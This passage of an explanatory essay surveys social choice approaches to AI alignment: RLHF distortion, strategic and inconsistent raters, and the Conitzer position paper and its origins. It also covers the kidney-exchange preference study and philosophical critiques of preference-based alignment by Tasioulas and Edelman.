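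Other researchers have asked how satisfied people would be on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the highest possible ratio of the best average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average the method delivers. A perfect method would score 1. The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. For large β, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, and RLHF does no better than about β. When developers keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit.

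One existing alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the β/2 limit. It trains a model whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival. In its simplest form it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each option a probability and picks one at random. For the 23 voters above, the probabilities are 7/11 for B, 3/11 for A and 1/11 for C, so the Borda winner, C, is the least likely choice.

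Some of the loss comes from the question raters are asked, whichever rule combines their answers. If a population splits evenly between two responses, developers cannot tell from one comparison per person whether people have weak preferences or strong opposing ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes newer work in which two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases, given some assumptions about how preferences vary. This supports the position paper's view that developers should consider the form of feedback as well as the rule for combining it.

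### Raters who exaggerate

People who know how a system will use their ratings may stop giving honest ones. Suppose three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. Honest ratings would average 5, but the third rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to the result they want, by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median (the middle rating) instead, the result is 6 whether the third rater reports 3 or 0.

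The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. A response that one person finds abhorrent gets the same median as one that all three consider fairly good. Conitzer and colleagues also noted that the guarantee holds only if raters' sole aim is to bring the median closer to their own rating. Someone trying to influence what a chatbot eventually tells millions of people has a more complicated aim.

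In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) modelled raters with that aim. They studied two training methods designed for people with diverse preferences and found that raters could gain by misreporting under both. With one method, a single dishonest rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that nobody, including that rater, cared about.

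If a method with *k* raters never rewards dishonesty, there are provably cases where it achieves no more than 1/*k* of the possible welfare, or a tenth with ten raters. The paper's compromise method estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median of the estimates, with an allowance for uncertainty. It makes lying nearly useless and still approaches the best result as data and raters accumulate, but only under extra assumptions about what the model can do.

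*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to ordinary RLHF. In its mathematical model, pooling everyone's ratings has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. Nobody gains by lying in such a lottery. However, RLHF shares this property only if raters never make mistakes and the training questions match those that users later ask. In practice neither condition holds exactly, so the objection still has force.

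### Raters who are unrepresentative or unsure

Even an ideal rule only combines the preferences of the people who took part. Researchers had mostly recruited raters through paid-task services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggested borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to represent them.

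*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) calculates how much feedback a representative sample must provide. The amount rises with the flexibility of the model, and halving the permitted error requires at least four times as many judgments. The calculation assumes random sampling from the whole population. Collecting more data from an unrepresentative group would only estimate that group's views more precisely.

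Another question is whether individuals have settled preferences to combine. Conitzer helped to test this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a study that asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant was to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. The researchers ran the study twice, recruiting 30 people and then 82, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

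People almost never changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On the controversial pairs, they went against their own usual choice about 10% to 14% of the time on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs. Haste does not seem to explain this, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers suggested that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal.

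The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. These figures, though close, aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while those of the same person used one session each and so had much less data. A better benchmark is an imaginary participant who always follows the same rule. Session models of that participant agreed 88.6% of the time, nine points more than those of the actual participants, which suggests that the actual participants were inconsistent.

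The samples were small and mostly American, and participants had no personal stake in the decisions, but the results still matter for RLCHF. Random inconsistency in people's answers partly cancels out in a large jury, except when the vote is close. In one of the kidney cases, participants chose the leading patient only 52.9% of the time. The version with predicted ratings is more vulnerable to this inconsistency because it needs an accurate model of each kind of person, and people answer least consistently on the close calls that reveal most about their priorities. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), by Keswani, Conitzer and others, gives a related warning about active learning, in which software picks the most informative question to ask next. How well this works depends on the software's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much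 their answers vary.

### From agenda to practice

The position paper introduced some AI researchers to an unfamiliar field. Its co-author Nathan Lambert, who works on RLHF, said in Interconnects' *reinventing llm alignment* that he had had "no idea" whole subfields of economics dealt with problems he was studying. Northwestern University now has a doctoral course on the subject, *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, whose reading list is mostly papers published since 2023.

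Researchers have developed the theory much further than they have tested it. Wojtowicz and colleagues came closest to testing the idea of modelling individuals' preferences first and combining them afterwards. They used real choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the chatbot data covered 2,387 people). They estimated each person's preferences from their choices, then calculated how everyone would fare under different rules.

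On the chatbot data, both ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Setting a minimum for each person prevented this but lowered the average. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences clashed with everyone else's. These results are calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody has yet shown that users of a retrained chatbot would notice the difference.

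None of these studies reports that an AI developer has trained a released model with RLCHF. Companies do not always disclose how they combine ratings, so some may use related methods privately. Many apply majority voting, a social choice rule, to their data, but they adopted it to reduce noise. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that the standard way of aligning leading models still "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, and that it was unclear what should replace this approach.

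## What Oxford contributed, and the dispute over preferences

Conitzer was the only one of the 2024 position paper's twelve authors to give an Oxford affiliation, and he listed the Institute second, after his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. Four of his co-authors worked in philosophy departments at Berkeley, Maryland and Ghent.

### A workshop in Berkeley

Conitzer and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgments that the paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop on social choice for AI ethics and safety at the University of California, Berkeley. They did not mention Oxford in the acknowledgments. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, funded the workshop, and three other organisations gave further support. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author, directs two of those three, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and a Kavli centre concerned with ethics and science.

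The timing also suggests that the work was done in the United States. Conitzer's Oxford appointment was for the summers, and the paper's reference list includes web pages accessed on 31 January 2024. Academics normally list every post they hold, so his second affiliation is weak evidence that the Institute shaped the paper.

The case for Oxford's influence has to rest on conversations, which often go unacknowledged. Conitzer had spent parts of several years among ethicists. *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, a short paper he published in August 2023 with both affiliations, addressed a problem that would interest the Institute's philosophers. He argued that ethics has nothing like the agreed mathematical frameworks of logic or probability, and that AI systems might do best to learn from human moral judgments, even though those are imperfect. But he based this argument partly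 on research he had done at Duke.

### Moral AI at Duke

Conitzer's interest in combining preferences goes back at least to his 2006 dissertation, and he applied it to ethics well before 2021. By 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, had recommended $200,000 for his project "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". Kumar (2016) described the plan in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*. Decisions by most AI systems were based only on consequences, whereas people also care about rights, promises, motives and roles such as parenthood. The team wanted to build these features into a system and use game theory and social choice theory to weigh them when they conflicted.

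Conitzer already saw a danger in copying people's moral views. He pointed out that if the same research had been done a hundred years earlier, the answers would have been much more racist and sexist, and that people a century from now may be appalled by how we treat animals. A system trained on today's answers could get stuck at today's level of moral development.

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested that when people disagree, a system could model several people's moral values and use those models to cast votes on the available options. This is close to the version of RLCHF that predicts individual ratings before combining them. All five authors were at Duke. Conitzer (2023) cited the paper in lecture slides for the social choice questions that arise when people disagree.

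The 2017 authors hoped that a combined system might be morally better than any one person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. But voting only cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, so a prejudice that most people share would remain.

### Ranking patients for a kidney

The main precursor of the position paper is an experiment on kidney exchange. Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing but incompatible donor. An exchange finds groups of such pairs who can swap donors, and an algorithm usually looks for the combination that gives the most patients a transplant. If several combinations tie, the algorithm has to choose between patients in some other way.

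Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break the ties. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient features should and should not matter. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking had 53 mentions in favour, and general health had 44.

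They turned these into eight imaginary patients and showed another 289 people all 28 possible pairs, asking each time who should get the kidney. From the answers they calculated a score for each patient, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores, and P is the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers patient i.

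| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Yes | 0.003 |

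The model therefore predicts that people choosing between the top two patients would favour the one without cancer about 81% of the time (1 divided by 1.236). The researchers pointed out that this does not mean saving that patient is four times as important as saving the other.

The researchers then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Most of the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed the results, so the ranking mattered much more than the exact numbers.

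Freedman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Online workers may not represent the public, and doctors, patients and donors would all need a say.

The study also shows how Conitzer's thinking developed. It pooled everyone's choices into a single scale, as developers do in ordinary RLHF, usually with the same formula. The position paper criticises this step. But Freedman and colleagues had already written in 2020 that someone would have to decide how to handle disagreement, and Freedman was by then at Berkeley, where the workshop later took place. The idea, the money and most of the collaborators came from outside Oxford. The Institute may have sharpened Conitzer's thinking, but he would probably have pursued the proposal without it.

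The one documented link to Tasioulas, the Institute's Director, also predates the Institute. The position paper cites *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016), which Tasioulas co-wrote while at King's College London. The 2016 paper came out of a project led by the computer scientist Francesca Rossi. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists a recommended grant of $275,000 for the project. Greene, Rossi and colleagues warned that relying only on combined preferences could produce results that break ethical principles. Tasioulas developed a broader objection to preferences after he moved to Oxford.

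### Are preferences the right standard?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed building machines to satisfy human preferences while leaving them uncertain what those preferences are. He presented the idea at the Institute in an Ethics in AI Colloquium under the name "assistance games". In such a game, a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine learns about them from what the person says and does. Because it may have misunderstood, it has a reason to ask before doing anything drastic and to let people switch it off.

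Russell's notion of preferences covers whole future lives, not just tastes such as liking one dessert more than another, so preferences can include wanting other people to do well or wanting promises kept.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, takes Russell's book as his main example of an approach he considers dominant among leading figures in AI. He calls it preference-based utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that best fulfils people's preferences overall. He asks why, on this view, the Romans should not have fed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators wanted to watch. A broader definition of preferences doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough crowd can still outweigh the Christians' wish to live, whereas a right to life is supposed to hold whatever the size of the crowd.

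Tasioulas also objects that preferences can be racist or misinformed, and that oppressed people may learn to want little. He concludes that moral philosophers have to ask what people should prefer. He grants that some philosophers defend revised versions of the theory, but criticizes Russell for barely acknowledging how contested it is.

His alternative, humanistic ethics, starts from the idea that there are many values with no common measure. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no single career is best for them, so there may be no best option for a machine to find. It also gives weight to how people reach a decision. A cancer patient may care only that the diagnosis is accurate, but a defendant has reason to want a human judge who can answer for the sentence.

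Finally, Tasioulas values taking part in government. He thinks a good life consists of successfully doing worthwhile things, so a government that made everyone content by putting a drug in the water supply would not give them good lives. Likewise, he thinks citizens have reason to govern themselves even if an algorithm would govern better. In an endnote, he criticises proposals for rule by algorithm because they often assume that politics exists to combine preferences.

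That endnote comes closest to social choice theory, but Tasioulas wrote it two years before the position paper and did not mention Conitzer. The position paper did not cite his essay either. He was criticising a way of thinking that he also found among philosophers. In an earlier version of the essay, *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he blamed his own discipline for often promoting a highly formal and systematic ethics. *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a related case for Aristotle's ethics over maximising subjective preferences.

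Conitzer partly agrees. In 2017, he and colleagues complained that most AI research used simple frameworks that judge acts by their consequences. Such a framework might permit killing a healthy patient to give their organs to five others, which most people consider immoral. He and Tasioulas both want AI systems to consider more than the total benefit of an act. They differ more over method, since Conitzer looks for the missing considerations in people's judgments and then tries to model them.

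### The reasons behind a ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) divides the preference-based view into separate claims. Two of them are that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. Someone could accept the first and still doubt that any sum of preferences determines what a machine should do for a group.

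In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise both because a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, each has arguments that the other could answer, but a record of their preferences makes the dispute look like a difference in taste. Even the rejection of slavery would appear in such a record as only a change in what people wanted.

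They are also dissatisfied with written principles, such as the constitutions that some companies give their models. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could mean supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. In one existing method, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, and their answers may mention kindness or support. It doesn't ask for a verdict, because that would divide people along familiar lines. Edelman and colleagues admit that most of this work is still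 theoretical.

Nine of the authors are at Oxford, though they list the University as their affiliation, not the Institute. The paper includes kidney exchange markets among its examples of preference-based systems. Its criticism only partly fits Conitzer's study, which began by asking people which features ought to count. But participants did not give reasons when they later chose between patients, so the scores cannot show whether they favoured younger patients for having more years to gain or for having lived fewer years.

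The two camps overlap, however. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research co-wrote both *Full-Stack Alignment* and the 2024 position paper.

### What the position paper can answer

The position paper does not depend on Russell's theory of ethics, although Russell co-wrote it. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theorists study ways of combining judgments as well as preferences. A judgment that an answer is safe, for example, can be true or false, and people can give reasons for it.

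Combining judgments is also difficult because the result can depend on which judgments are counted. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Two of the three consider it safe and two consider it helpful, yet two want it withheld. The chatbot therefore gives the answer if the developer counts votes on safety and helpfulness separately, but not if the developer counts votes on whether to give it.

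The authors also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, and cite Greene and colleagues for the idea. People would rank a chatbot's answers and justify their rankings using a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to score an answer on each principle separately, and then to combine the scores. This includes some of the reasons that Edelman and colleagues find missing and allows for several values, as Tasioulas wants.

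But if "do not help anyone to kill" is one of ten principles that vote, the other nine may outvote it. Greene and colleagues had proposed something stricter in 2016, with the basic ethical laws as hard constraints that no quantity of preferences could override. Someone who believes in inviolable rights wants the principle that protects them to prevail every time, even though a voter with that power in an election among people would be a dictator.

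Researchers who correct people's feedback for bias or confusion seem to assume that a truer set of values lies underneath. In the position paper's best reply to its critics, Conitzer and colleagues ask whether these values correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse the corrections to remove inconvenient opinions. These questions are a serious problem for anyone who wants to separate real values from addictions and slogans. A company that is allowed to decide which of its users' wishes are authentic has a great deal of power over them.

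### Can a fair procedure be enough?

The underlying disagreement is about whether a fair procedure can settle what an AI system should do before anyone has decided which reasons count. Suppose 60% of a representative jury would like a chatbot to mock a religious minority. A developer could prevent this by choosing a rule that protects whoever is worst off. But a developer who chooses the rule for that reason has already decided that the minority's complaint matters more than the majority's amusement.

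John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave the best-known defence of keeping such questions apart. He argued that political arguments should not start from ethical truth, because reasonable people disagree about it. Tasioulas replies that to say we owe respect to people who disagree with us is itself to make an ethical claim. He seems to be right, but people may be able to share that claim while disagreeing about nearly everything else. For example, they can agree that everyone should have an equal say without agreeing on what makes a life good.

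Conitzer and colleagues mention that an earlier vote could choose the principles, but someone would still have to decide who votes in it and what is on the ballot. Edelman and colleagues try to avoid the problem by limiting what can count as a value without saying which values are best. But ruling out a compulsion to keep scrolling as a value still requires taking a view about reasons.

Tasioulas also needs procedures for making collective decisions. In his interview with the Blog of the APA, he said that philosophers have no political authority to decide these questions and can only improve the public's discussion of them. If citizens still disagree after a good discussion, they will have to vote, and social choice theorists know more than anyone about how votes go wrong. His view counts most clearly against the simulated election, where software predicts people's opinions and nobody takes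 part. The citizens' assemblies that the position paper also suggests are much closer to what he wants.

In practice, Conitzer has combined the two approaches. In his blog essay with Leben, he treated some output as unacceptable from any system, whatever users want. In the kidney study, he and his colleagues used public preferences only to choose between matchings that gave transplants to as many patients as possible. They set that limit themselves because they had not asked anyone to weigh one favoured patient against two others.
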